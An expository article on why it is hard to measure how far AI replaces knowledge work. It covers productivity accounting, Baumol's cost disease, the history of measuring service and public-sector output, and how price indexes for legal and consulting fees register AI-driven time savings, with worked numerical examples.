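# Measuring how far AI replaces knowledge work when the output of that work is hard to measure

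## What has to be measured, and why knowledge work makes it hard

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is mainly information, judgement or advice. Lawyers, programmers, consultants, teachers and researchers do it for much of their day. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft contracts, write software and summarise research, and governments, firms and workers want to know how much of this work the systems are taking over. Answering that requires measuring both the output of the work and the human labour that goes into it. Statisticians can count the labour in hours, though imperfectly. Economists have struggled since the 1960s to measure the output, and every estimate of how far AI replaces knowledge work faces the same difficulty.

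### The basic terms

Output is what work delivers to its user, in quantity and quality, as distinct from the effort behind it. When a lawyer drafts a contract that holds up, the contract is the output and the hours spent on it are input. The OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for national statistical offices, defines productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of input, where "volume" means quantity with price changes removed. No single measure of productivity serves every purpose, and two are in common use.

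Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined: labour, machines, software and the rest. Nobody observes TFP directly. The handbook of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* gives its growth as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

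Each input's share is its fraction of the value of output. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is 0.4 and labour's 0.6, TFP grows by 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8%. That 0.8% includes the effects of new technology, better management and economies of scale. Any error in the 3% causes an equal error in measured technical progress.

To convert spending into volume, statisticians divide it by a price index, which tracks what the same purchase costs over time. Suppose spending on legal services rises from $100 million to $110 million while the index rises from 100 to 104. Dividing $110 million by 1.04 gives $105.8 million, so clients bought 5.8% more legal services. This method works if the purchase stays the same. If it improves, the national accounts should count the improvement as extra volume, an adjustment called quality adjustment. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in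 *Making AI Count*, point out that statistical offices apply quality adjustment techniques mostly to goods such as cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. The quality of AI services is intangible and changes fast.

A task is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause. Substitution is AI doing a task that a person would otherwise have been paid to do, and augmentation is AI helping a person who still does the task. Whether a use of AI counts as substitution or augmentation depends on how large a unit of work is treated as the task. When a lawyer reviews a contract with software that finds the liability clauses, the software substitutes for the lawyer in finding clauses and augments the lawyer in reviewing the contract. In the economic model of *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), adoption is never purely substitution or augmentation, because somebody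 has to supervise the tool, which takes up some of the same limited time and attention that the worker needs for other work.

### Drucker's complaint

The management writer Peter Drucker (1999), in *Knowledge-Worker Productivity*, held that the great managerial achievement of the twentieth century was a fifty-fold rise in the productivity of manual workers in manufacturing, and that work on the productivity of knowledge workers had barely begun. He expected it to stand in 2000 roughly where the work on manual productivity had stood in 1900. (Even the manual figure is loose. Drucker put the growth at 3% a year over some 120 years, which compounds to about thirty-five-fold.)

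Drucker credited the rise in manual workers' productivity to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who broke jobs into motions, timed them and cut out the useless ones. Taylor's method assumes the task is already decided, as when an assembly-line worker puts a wheel on a chassis. An engineer or a nurse has to decide what to do next, and often spends the day on work other than their main task. A factory product only has to meet a minimum standard of quality, but in most knowledge work, Drucker wrote, "quality is the essence of the output". A medical laboratory that runs more tests has achieved little if the results are unreliable.

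Drucker thought the main trouble was disagreement about what the task is. He considered measuring quality a smaller problem, since surgeons already had survival rates and other professions could make do with judgement. He described a hospital whose nurses disagreed over whether their job was patient care or satisfying the physicians, but agreed that paperwork, flowers and telephone calls kept them from it. The hospital gave these chores to a clerk, and the nurses' productivity more than doubled within four months.

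The main measure in that story was the time nurses spent at patients' beds, which is an input, whereas Drucker wanted to measure results. Patient satisfaction also more than doubled, which suggests that something real had improved. People who measure AI's effect on office work can make the same mistake, because hours are easy to count.

### Why the output resists measurement

Advice has no natural unit. One tax adviser tells a client in a single sentence to put off selling a business until next year, while another writes forty pages that lead to the same decision. The second adviser produced far more if we count pages, but the same amount if we count decisions. Coyle and Poquiz raise a similar problem for music, asking whether the unit of a song is its duration or its complexity, and whether a song made by AI should count the same as one by Taylor Swift. AI makes the problem worse because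 text now costs almost nothing to produce, so any measure that counts pages will show a very large increase in output, whether or not clients get better advice.

The quality of work may also become apparent only long after it is finished and paid for. In 1994 Argentina began to issue bonds under an agreement that ranked its payments on them at least equally with its other obligations, according to the law firm Cadwalader. Argentina later defaulted, and in 2005 and 2010 it gave new bonds to creditors who accepted a restructuring. Others held out and sued. On 26 October 2012 a US appeals court rejected Argentina's arguments against repaying them $1.33 billion, according to FindLaw's *2nd Circuit*, and the ruling barred the country from paying the new bonds without making comparable payments on the old ones. Eighteen years after the agreement, the wording of one sentence had helped the holdouts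 and hurt Argentina. Most contracts never reach a court, so most drafting is never tested this way.

Buyers of some services may never learn how good the service was. Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists: The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which the buyer can judge before purchase, and wine, which he can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality may stay unknown to the buyer. The seller of a credence good is an expert who also diagnoses what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use car repair to explain why the buyer stays uninformed. The customer can see whether the car runs after the repair, but if it does, he cannot tell whether it needed a new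 engine or a small adjustment, and he may not know which of the two he got.

For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one patient with one x-ray to 180 Swiss dentists. He had a superficial spot of decay that needed no filling, according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the 180 still recommended between one and six fillings, and together they proposed treating at least thirteen different teeth. Dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had spare capacity, recommended unnecessary treatment more often. Measuring output by the number of fillings or the francs charged would have counted this unnecessary work as additional output. The researchers could identify the error only because they already knew the right answer, which a client with a legal or financial question seldom does.

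Other results depend on the client as much as on the professional. Drucker judged a teacher by how many students learn anything, which no teacher can produce alone. His comparison of schools in American inner cities has this problem. Private schools got better results than the public schools next door, and he thought a major reason was that they set themselves the task of "enabling those who want to learn, to learn". But a school that serves those who want to learn also has different students, whose own effort contributes to the results. Crediting the whole difference to the teachers, or later to teaching software, would include the students' contribution in the measure of the teaching.

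Finally, much professional work is valuable for what it prevents. In 2008, General Motors was paying off a financing of about $300 million, and its law firm drafted the papers to release the lenders' claims on the company's assets. A paralegal's search mistakenly included a filing that secured a separate $1.5 billion loan. People at General Motors, its law firm, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's law firm reviewed the drafts, and nobody noticed the error, according to CFO's account of the court's opinion. It came to light after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, and Hinshaw's *Paralegal's Mistake Costs Lender (JPMorgan Chase) a $1.5 Billion Security Interest* (2015) reports that the appeals court found the lenders had lost their security. If a reviewer had caught the error, the visible output would have been a short comment on a draft. When a review finds no errors, its output doesn't show whether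 the draft was correct or the reviewer missed something.

Measuring quality by the absence of reported problems does not avoid this difficulty. Drucker writes that in the 1920s the American telephone company AT&T tried to define good service by its repairmen as "no complaints" and soon found that only extremely unhappy customers complained.

### One hundred contracts

The following example sets these obstacles aside to illustrate what a perfect measure would show. A legal team reviews 100 contracts a year. Each takes 10 hours, and the team charges $300 an hour, so the year's work comes to 1,000 hours and $300,000. The team then adopts an AI tool that cuts the time to 4 hours a contract without changing the quality of the reviews, so the same 100 contracts take 400 hours.

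True output is unchanged at 100 contracts, reviewed as well as before. True output per hour rises from 0.1 contracts to 0.25, a factor of 2.5. TFP rises by less, because the tool is an input too. If it costs $30,000 a year and an hour of labour still counts for $300, total input falls from $300,000 to $150,000 and TFP doubles. The same change may look quite different in a price index built on hourly rates.

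AI has taken over 60% of the hours, but none of the contracts if a lawyer still signs off each one. Measured in jobs, the 600 hours equal about a third of one full-time post. All three answers are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline. But the whole calculation assumes "exactly the same quality", which nobody in a real firm can readily check.

### Six quantities that often pass for one

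Reports about AI and work tend to mix up six things: what AI can do, how much people use it, how it changes the time and quality of a task, what it does to a firm's output, how much labour employers then want, and what happens to national productivity. Each can change without the next one changing. In *Position*, Lee (2026) argues that machine-learning researchers should take up labour-market forecasting, draws most of these distinctions, and stresses that capability does not imply adoption.

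A tool that can review contracts in 4 hours may sit unused because the client forbids uploading its documents, the partners distrust it, or the firm's files are disorganised. Lee lists cost, governance and the fit between what AI produces and what the next step in the work requires among the factors that limit use. Use does not always rise smoothly with capability. In the model of *The Directions of Technical Change*, a small gain in capability near the point where a tool becomes worth using can sharply increase use among some workers and leave it unchanged among others. Recorded use can also jump without any change in behaviour. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and asked about any business function instead. Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the share answering yes went from 10% to 17%.

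Using AI, in turn, may not save time. A lawyer who has AI summarise each contract and then reads every line anyway uses AI heavily but still spends 10 hours. Records of use cannot show this. For instance, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) bases its evidence on firms' use of ChatGPT on messages sorted by content, which contain no information about the finished work or how long it took.

A faster task also doesn't mean that the firm produces more. The legal team saves 600 hours but still reviews 100 contracts, because the number depends on how many deals its clients make. In other firms, a slower step, such as negotiation with the other side, limits output. Counting contracts may miss part of the gain. Coyle and Poquiz mention faster turnaround and fewer errors, and cite the airline Qantas, which used AI to plan routes and saved fuel.

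When AI raises a firm's output, the firm's demand for labour can rise or fall. At 4 hours a contract, the team needs its original 1,000 hours if clients send 250 contracts. If a lower bill brings in 180, output rises by 80% and hours fall by 28%. If it brings in 300, hours rise by 20%, so AI has substituted for labour in the task while increasing the firm's overall demand for labour. Causation can also run from labour to AI because, as Lee observes, a shortage of workers is a reason to buy AI.

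Surveys so far show little effect on employment. Goldschlag reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in February 2026, and that more than 95% of firms said it had not affected their employment. The rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms using AI, 44% said it augmented their workers and 10% said it replaced tasks. However, these percentages count firms and reflect what managers believe. The legal team could lose 600 hours of contract work to AI, move its lawyers to other matters and truthfully report no effect on employment.

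National productivity also depends on what share of working hours the task takes up and how people use the hours they save. Suppose contract review takes up 0.1% of a country's working hours and every team cuts its time by 60%. If the freed lawyers then produce as much per hour as the average worker, national output and output per hour both rise by 0.06%. If they produce half as much, both rise by 0.03%. If they find no other work, output stays the same but total hours fall, so output per hour still rises by 0.06%.

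## Earlier attempts to measure services and public professions

Because nobody could measure what services produced, economists disagreed about whether services improved more slowly than factories or only seemed to. They worked on the question for decades, first in private services and then in government. Their methods, including those that failed, are the starting point for measuring how AI affects professional work.

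### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the American economist William Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, labour productivity in his model grows faster over the long run in the "progressive" sector than in the "non-progressive" one. Manufacturing is the usual example of a progressive sector, and services are the usual example of a non-progressive one.

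Suppose a country has 100 chair makers and 100 teachers. Each produces one chair or one lesson a day and earns $100, so a chair and a lesson both cost $100. New machines then double the chair makers' output, while the teachers work as before. Wages double to $200 for both groups, because schools that kept paying $100 would lose their teachers to the factories. A chair now takes half a day and still costs $100, but a lesson costs $200.

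If people keep buying equal numbers of chairs and lessons, some chair makers have to become teachers. About 67 workers now make 133 chairs, and the other 133 give 133 lessons. At the original prices, national output has risen by 33%. A second doubling of chair makers' productivity raises it by only 20%, and a third by 11%, because fewer workers are making chairs each time. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The sector with slower productivity growth becomes more expensive and employs more of the workforce, and national growth falls towards that sector's rate.

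In two hypothetical countries, half the workers have stayed in teaching and wages have doubled. In the first, students learn as much from a lesson as they used to. In the second, better methods let them learn twice as much. If statisticians in both countries count lessons, they will record the same 100 lessons a day, the same spending of $20,000, a doubled price per lesson and no growth in teachers' productivity. But in the second country, the cost of learning a given amount has not risen.

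The rising price of lessons follows from measuring output by the number of lessons, so it is not separate evidence for the cost disease. The same problem can affect studies of whole economies. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006) found that technologically stagnant US industries had rising relative prices and falling relative real output between 1948 and 2001. An industry with unrecorded productivity gains would appear stagnant in such a study, and statisticians would record its growing revenue as higher prices.

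### Griliches and the unmeasurable sectors

Official figures showed US output per hour rising about 2.4-fold in goods production between 1948 and 1989, but only 1.5-fold in the group of services that includes business, health and personal services. In his introduction to *Output Measurement in the Service Sectors*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1992) thought that slower technical change and poor measurement could both have contributed to the gap.

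Where statisticians had no usable prices for an industry, they assumed that its output grew in proportion to some input, usually labour, so their figures showed no productivity growth whatever happened. Griliches listed government, universities, banking and business services among the sectors they treated this way. Estimates of growth in bank output varied widely with the method. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, extrapolated bank output from employment and put its growth at 0.7% a year for 1984 to 1988. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted cheques and loans and got 3.6%. Dennis Fixler and Kimberly Zieschang, writing in the same volume, estimated the services attached to each type of loan and deposit and got 8.8%.

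More data would not have solved every case. Griliches asked what quantity of services a company buys when it keeps a law firm on retainer. Computers had published specifications, but lawyers and doctors had no equivalent, and nobody had researched which of their characteristics mattered. Even a good count could mislead when methods changed. A new laser operation had made gall bladder treatment much cheaper, but statisticians classed it as a different procedure from the old surgery. They therefore recorded the saving as a fall in health care output and missed the gain in productivity.

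His introduction also describes errors in the other direction. BLS overstated the productivity of petrol stations because it left out the work of customers who now filled their own tanks. A study of child care by Swati Mukerjee and Anne Dryden Witte measured output in hours of care and found that staff hours per child had declined nationally as the industry grew. Counting hours of care alone would therefore overstate the industry's growth. Similar errors can occur in office work, where a client may end up checking what an adviser used to check, and a firm may deliver more documents with less attention to each.

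Griliches (1994) imagined a scale of measurability, with wheat at one end and lawyers' services at the other, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*. He classed agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities as reasonably measurable, and construction, trade, finance, government and other services as difficult to measure. The measurable sectors' share of US output fell from 48.7% in 1947 to 30.9% in 1990, and over three-quarters of computer investment had gone into the difficult sectors. Griliches considered this the main reason the gains from computers did not appear in the statistics, a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow had made famous.

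However, the growth of the hard-to-measure sectors cannot by itself explain much of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. Suppose official figures had always understated these sectors' productivity growth by one percentage point a year. As their share rose from 51.3% to 69.1%, the error in the national figure would have grown from 0.51 to 0.69 points. That increase would explain only 0.18 points of the slowdown, while Griliches put the fall in US TFP growth between the 1960s and the 1970s at 2 points. Mismeasurement could account for the rest only if it had worsened within these sectors.

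A change in how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated service output may account for part of the measured productivity slowdown. According to Triplett and Bosworth (2004), in *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector*, BEA once estimated some service output from employment and added an adjustment based on productivity in manufacturing. When direct data became available for some industries, BEA used them there and kept extrapolating from labour elsewhere, but without the adjustment. Dropping this generous assumption would look like a slowdown in the data. Griliches did not claim to have shown that mismeasurement caused the slowdown, and called the case against the various suspected causes "not proven".

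Poor measurement of a service distorts GDP when consumers or governments buy it. If a law firm improves its advice to a car manufacturer and statisticians miss the improvement, the benefit still shows up in the manufacturer's output, so GDP is right but the gain appears in the wrong industry. Mismeasuring medicine and schooling is therefore a bigger problem for GDP than mismeasuring corporate law.

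### Triplett and Bosworth after 1995

Growth in US output per hour rose from 1.3% a year between 1973 and 1995 to 2.6% a year between 1995 and 2000. Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth, economists at the Brookings Institution, examined 27 service industries in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries* (2003). In the 22 industries with data back to 1977, output-weighted growth in output per worker rose from 1.0% a year before 1995 to 3.0% after it, and growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.1% to 1.4%. They concluded that "Baumol's Disease has been cured". In their 2004 book, which covers 29 service industries up to 2001, they attributed 73% of US labour productivity growth after 1995 to services.

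Triplett and Bosworth then asked whether the surge in productivity growth was a statistical illusion. Better measurement creates a false acceleration when statisticians apply it to recent years but not to earlier ones, as had happened in medical care. In 1992, BLS began to publish new producer price indexes for medical services, which rose more slowly than the consumer price indexes that the national accounts had used. An overlap period confirmed that the difference came from the method, not from cheaper care. Labour productivity growth in medical care went from −0.5% a year before 1995 to +0.7% afterwards, and they attributed the whole change to the new indexes.

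Even the new figures probably understated growth in medical care. Triplett had recalculated the output of one part of it, mental health services, using the new BLS indexes and separate price indexes for the treatment of depression. Available government data implied that this output had fallen by 1.4% a year, but his recalculation for 1990 to 1995 showed it rising by 5.0% a year.

For the other industries they left the question open, so their work doesn't show what share of the surge was real. The case for real growth rests on observable changes, such as the reorganisation of railways and trucking after deregulation, scanners in shops, and cash machines and online services at banks. But some of the measured surge is doubtful. Leaving out a single industry, securities brokerage, cuts the simple average acceleration across the 22 industries from 1.4 points to 0.8. A few years earlier, BEA had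 measured brokerage output by the number of trades, and Griliches had objected that this counted a $1,000 trade and a $1 million trade as equal. When the industries are weighted by size, though, the acceleration without brokerage was still about 1.4 points, as large as in the economy as a whole.

Hartwig, in *Productivity Growth in Service Industries* (2006), questioned whether the cost disease had been cured. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2022), found that it had contributed importantly to the slowdown in US productivity growth since the Second World War. Triplett and Bosworth did establish, however, that services can improve as fast as manufacturing, and that using a different price index can change an industry's measured growth from negative to positive.

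### Government output without prices

Public services are harder still to measure, because users of a state school or a public hospital usually pay no price that statisticians can use. These services make up about 20% of GDP in the UK, 14% in the United States and between 19% and 24% in the other G7 countries, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023). Statisticians have used three methods to measure them, each needing more data than the last.

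The simplest method is to set output equal to input. Suppose an immigration office employs 100 caseworkers, who decide 10,000 applications a year, and has no other costs. If new software lets them decide 12,500, the office still has 100 caseworkers, so statisticians record no extra output. If the office instead uses the software to decide the same 10,000 applications with 80 caseworkers, recorded output falls by 20%. Measured productivity growth is zero in both cases, and would also be zero if the software made the decisions worse.

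Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still applies this rule to immigration, defence and a residual group of other government services. The ONS reports that higher asylum spending substantially increased the inputs to immigration services in 2023. Under the rule, their recorded output rose by the same proportion.

The next method is to count activities, such as pupils taught or operations performed. An operation is worth more than a telephone consultation, so the ONS weights each activity by its cost:

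Output growth = sum over all activities of (share of total cost in the first year × growth in the number of activities)

Suppose operations account for two-thirds of a health service's costs and consultations for one-third. If operations grow by 3% and consultations by 6%, output grows by 2 + 2 = 4%. If inputs grow by 1%, productivity rises by about 3%.

Weighting output by cost can hide a productivity gain when a service finds a cheaper way to do the same thing. For example, a hospital might perform 600 procedures with an overnight stay, at £3,000 each, and 400 as day cases, at £2,000 each. The next year it might perform 400 with a stay and 600 as day cases, with patients doing equally well. Its cost-weighted output would fall from £2.6 million to £2.4 million, or by 7.7%, although it performed 1,000 procedures in both years. Its costs would also fall by 7.7%, so productivity would appear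 unchanged. Giving both types of procedure the same weight would keep output constant and show productivity rising by 8.3%. Weighting a law firm's work by cost would create the same problem if the firm moved routine reviews from partners to software.

### Quality adjustment after the Atkinson Review

Counting operations does not measure whether patients recovered. In 2005 the economist Tony Atkinson delivered an independent review of how the UK measured government output. He recommended that statisticians adjust output for quality and credit each service only with its own contribution to the outcome. If exam results improve because parents hire tutors, for example, the improvement should not count as school output.

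The ONS adds estimates of quality change to its activity counts. The hospital estimates use survival after operations, estimated health gains, waiting times and patient surveys. The school estimates use exam attainment, pupils' well-being and the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others. The estimates for courts and prisons use measures such as delays and reoffending. Several of these adjustments require a judgement about how important different aims are. For example, to combine reoffending with prison safety and other aims, statisticians took the weights from the official inspection regime, reasoning that elected ministers had set it.

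Quality adjustments can raise or lower measured growth considerably. The ONS estimated that education output grew by 1.4% in 2023 on activity counts alone, and by 2.9% after adjusting for better attainment. The output of public order services, which include courts, prisons, probation and fire services, grew by 2.9% before adjustment but fell by 4.7% after it, because court delays lengthened and reoffending rose. Inputs grew by 4.9%, so productivity fell by 9.1%, and most of that decline would not have shown up in a count of cases.

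Attributing results to the service remains the weakest part, because grades depend on the pupils as well as the school, as in Drucker's comparison of inner-city schools. *Public Sector Productivity* (Watson, Hoskins and Ortega-Argilés, 2025) describes an alternative from US health care research by David Cutler and colleagues, which values treatment by the years of healthy life it adds and compares that value with spending per patient. If a drug replaces expensive surgery and works nearly as well, the gain appears in this measure immediately. But few services have a common unit comparable to a year of healthy life.

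### The UK review of March 2025

In June 2023 the British finance minister asked the head of the statistical service, Ian Diamond, to re-examine these methods. The UK Statistics Authority published the resulting report, *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, in 2025. It addresses several problems that automation also raises.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to measure the output of welfare administration by counting case files. Universal Credit replaced six older benefits, so a claimant who used to have several files now has one. If every file counts the same and inputs stay constant, merging six into one cuts measured productivity by 83%. The UK Statistics Authority put the possible fall at up to 86%, even though the reform was meant to remove duplicated work. In 2018 the ONS gave up its count and went back to setting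 output equal to input. Diamond's team proposed weighting files by the value of the benefits they deliver, which gives a combined file credit for the files it replaces. After this and other changes, the ONS revised annual productivity growth in social security for 2010 to 2019 from −0.5% to +1.0%.

The review team also proposed a way to value prevention. A programme that helps people stop smoking costs little, so cost weights give it little importance, even if it prevents expensive cancer operations. The team suggested valuing such a programme by multiplying the cost of the later treatment by the reduction in its probability. A £100 programme that lowers the chance of a £20,000 operation by two percentage points would count as £400 of output. The same formula could apply to legal review, where much of the value lies in preventing disputes, but it needs good evidence on how many disputes the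 review prevents.

In its article on 2023, published in March 2026, the ONS measured 61.9% of public service output directly. The other 38.1% still shows no productivity growth by definition. The ONS now adjusts output for quality in seven of its eleven service areas: health care, education, adult social care, children's social care, public order and safety, social security administration and tax administration.

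GDP does not yet include these quality adjustments. The UK plans to include them, for the first time since 2010, when it adopts the new international accounting standard. Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, estimates that the latest methods would have raised measured growth in public service output by about 0.5 points a year since 1997, and UK GDP growth by 0.1 points, which is consistent with public services making up about a fifth of GDP. Over 25 years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make measured GDP about 2.5% larger.

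On the revised figures, the productivity of UK public services grew by 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, although it grew by 0.9% a year from 2010. Heys argues that the results challenge the old assumption, rooted in Baumol's theory, that public services cannot become more productive. The challenge is limited because 0.2% a year is slow, and Baumol's mechanism requires only that one sector improve more slowly than another.

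### The critique of cost weights

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, make a more basic objection. They examine what happens when researchers use the cost of a public service as its output and then calculate TFP in the standard way:

Measured TFP = (r × K + w × L) ÷ f(K, L)

Here K is capital, L is labour, r and w are their prices adjusted for general inflation, and f(K, L) is the amount the service could produce from those inputs with current technology. The numerator contains costs but no information about what users received.

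Their example for prices is a local authority that renegotiates its contracts for utilities or medical supplies. Suppose it buys the same quantities for 10% less and delivers the same services. Costs fall by 10% and the denominator does not change, so measured TFP falls by 10%, although productivity has not changed. A pay rise for staff would raise measured TFP in the same way.

Better technology also lowers measured TFP. Kuosmanen and Zhou imagine a clinic that adopts a free AI chatbot to screen patients' enquiries. If the same staff can now handle 25% more cases, the bottom of the fraction rises by 25% and the top stays the same, so measured TFP falls by 20%. They think this helps explain why one widely used database shows TFP falling substantially in education and in health and social work in both the UK and Finland between 1995 and 2020.

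They extend the argument to weighted activity counts. If statisticians recalculate the average cost of each activity every year and multiply it by the number of activities, the total always equals the amount spent. Suppose the clinic spends £1 million and handles 10,000 cases at £100 each. With the chatbot, it handles 12,500 cases for the same money, at £80 each, so the total is still £1 million.

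The ONS, however, fixes the weights for each pair of years in the first year, so it would value the 12,500 cases at £100 each and record 25% more output. Its index therefore registers a gain from the chatbot, as long as somebody counts the cases. Kuosmanen and Zhou have a stronger case where nobody counts the output, and in their wider point that cost is a poor guide to value. Diamond's team agreed that cost weights are not a strong metric but kept most of them for lack of an alternative. Kuosmanen and Zhou would replace them with valuations drawn from surveys or from people's behaviour, as environmental economists do for clean air.

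### Which repairs worked, and how long they took

Measurement improved most for products with a fixed description. In 1961 a committee led by the economist George Stigler recommended better price measurement, but US national accounts went on treating computer prices as constant until 1986. BEA then introduced an index that adjusted for each machine's features, and recorded computer prices began to fall by 15% or more a year. The index alone accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. It also exaggerated computer makers' productivity, because BEA did not treat semiconductors the same way and the makers appeared to use fewer components than they did.

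Medicine and schooling came next. It helped that hospitals and schools handle many similar cases and that somebody records what happens to them afterwards. Progress was still slow. Griliches described the gall bladder problem in 1992, but the ONS did not give equal weight to equivalent inpatient and day-case procedures until March 2025. Twenty years passed between Atkinson's report and Diamond's review, which extended Atkinson's approach to welfare and tax administration. Diamond's work took less than two years, but in *Public services productivity* (2025), Heys and Prestwood, who worked on the review at the ONS, credit 15 years of earlier research.

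Measurement has improved least for services with several aims and no individual customer. Defence has no output measure, and the ONS published its first estimates of police productivity growth in March 2026. The police estimates count criminal investigations, missing persons cases and serious road collisions in England and Wales, without adjusting for quality. The remaining 45% of police output is still assumed to equal input.

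Professional work spans the same range. An accountant's standard tax returns or a software team's routine support requests resemble hospital procedures because they are numerous and alike, and someone could check a sample later. Strategic advice and complex litigation are closer to defence. The output of private firms is also harder to measure because no public body collects their clients' outcomes as the National Health Service collects survival rates.

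Even the better measures may be too imprecise to show AI's effect in a single year. Watson and colleagues report that when the ONS revised its quarterly figures, the estimated shortfall in UK public service productivity in 2023, compared with 2019, shrank from 8.7% to 4.3%. If AI had raised productivity by 1% in every public service that year, the gain would have been less than a quarter as large as that revision.

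## How price indexes turn professional fees into output

Law firms, consultancies and software companies charge for their work, so statisticians have a record of what buyers paid, which they lack for state schools and police forces. They convert that revenue into output with one division:

Real output = revenue ÷ (price index ÷ 100)

If a price index rises two percentage points a year too fast, measured output and productivity growth are each two points a year too low. Measured growth therefore depends on whether statisticians price a contract review or an hour of a lawyer's time, because AI changes how many hours a review takes.

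### What statisticians price

Statistical offices compare their methods for services in an international forum called the Voorburg Group. For professional work, they rely mainly on repeat fees, hourly rates and model contracts.

A repeat fee is the price of a service that firms sell repeatedly in the same form, such as a standard tax return. If the fee goes from $400 to $420, the price has risen by 5%, however long the accountant spends on the return. Repeat fees don't work as a price measure for services that differ each time, which include most litigation and consulting.

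An hour of work is easier to compare from year to year. Statistics Norway's *Legal activities, price index* (2009) uses the average hourly charge-out rate, which is what a firm bills for an hour of a lawyer's time. The agency collects separate rates for partners, senior lawyers and junior associates, and for different kinds of client, from households to foreign companies. It asks firms for the rates they actually invoiced, but accepts list rates from firms that cannot supply invoiced ones. Using hourly rates as prices assumes that an hour always contains the same amount of legal work.

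The United States prices most management consulting with model contracts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services*, which describes indexes introduced in 2007, the agency selects particular projects from each firm and then keeps asking what the same project would cost now:

Price = (each consultant's hours × hourly rate, added up) × realization rate + billed expenses

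The realization rate is the revenue a firm received for a project divided by what it would have received if every consultant had billed every hour without a discount. Suppose a project takes 200 hours at a list rate of $250 an hour, or $50,000, and the client pays $45,000, so the realization rate is 90%. A year later, the list rate is $260, but the client has negotiated a deeper discount and the realization rate is 85%. The price for the same project is now $44,200, so it has fallen by 1.8% even though the list rate has risen by 4%.

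As discounts grew, US law firms collected a smaller share of their standard hourly rates, falling from about 93% in 2005 to less than 83% in 2016. An index of list rates would have overstated their price growth by about one percentage point a year.

The hours in a model contract stay the same from month to month "unless the number of hours required to provide the service changes". If it does, BLS updates the hours and records the result as a change in price. The index can therefore reflect the time saved when a tool does the same project in fewer hours.

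Executive search firms are an exception because they usually charge a percentage of the first-year pay of the executive they place. A 30% fee on pay of $400,000 is $120,000. The fee does not depend on hours, so if a firm uses AI to halve the time a search takes and charges the same percentage, its measured price stays the same and its measured output per hour doubles.

### One hundred contracts under three billing rules

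The legal team from the earlier example reviews 100 contracts a year at $300 an hour. AI cuts the time per contract from 10 hours to 4 without changing the quality, so true output per hour rises 2.5-fold. The measured change depends on how the team bills its clients and which kind of price index statisticians use.

If the team bills by the hour, its revenue falls from $300,000 to $120,000. An index of hourly rates does not change, so real output appears to fall by 60%, even though clients bought exactly as much legal work as before. Hours also fall by 60%, so measured output per hour is flat.

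BLS's consulting method, applied to the same contracts, gives the right answer. The price of a review falls from $3,000 (10 hours × $300) to $1,200 (4 hours × $300), so the index falls from 100 to 40. Dividing $120,000 by 0.4 gives $300,000, so output is unchanged and output per hour rises 2.5-fold. But someone at the firm has to notice and report the change in hours. If they leave the old 10 hours in the model, the index stays at 100 and the measured gain disappears.

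Suppose the team instead charges a fixed fee of $3,000 and does not lower it. Revenue is still $300,000. At list rates, 4 hours are worth $1,200, but the client pays $3,000, so the realization rate is 250%. The published method again gives the right answer if the firm updates both the hours and the realization rate. The calculated price is 4 × $300 × 250% = $3,000, which is unchanged, so output per hour has risen 2.5-fold.

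The price index is wrong if the firm updates only the hours or only the realization rate. If it recalculates the realization rate from the hours its lawyers worked but leaves 10 hours in the model, the price becomes 10 × $300 × 250%, or $7,500. The index rises to 250, real output appears to fall to $120,000, and measured output per hour is flat. If it updates the hours but leaves the realization rate at 100%, the price appears to fall to $1,200, real output to rise to $750,000, and output per hour to rise more than sixfold. The published index doesn't show how often firms make these reporting errors.

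Finally, suppose the team cuts its fixed fee to $1,500, so revenue is $150,000. An index that tracks the price of the contract falls to 50, so real output is unchanged at $300,000 and output per hour is 2.5 times as high. The consulting method gives the same result, since 4 × $300 × 125% is also $1,500. An index of list hourly rates stays at 100, so output appears to halve. Because hours fall by 60%, measured output per hour rises by only 25%.

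The table shows measured output per hour after the team adopts AI, as a multiple of its earlier level. The true multiple is 2.5 in every row.

| How the team bills | Revenue | Index of the contract's price | Index of list hourly rates | Index of revenue received per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 an hour | $120,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed fee, still $3,000 | $300,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed fee, cut to $1,500 | $150,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

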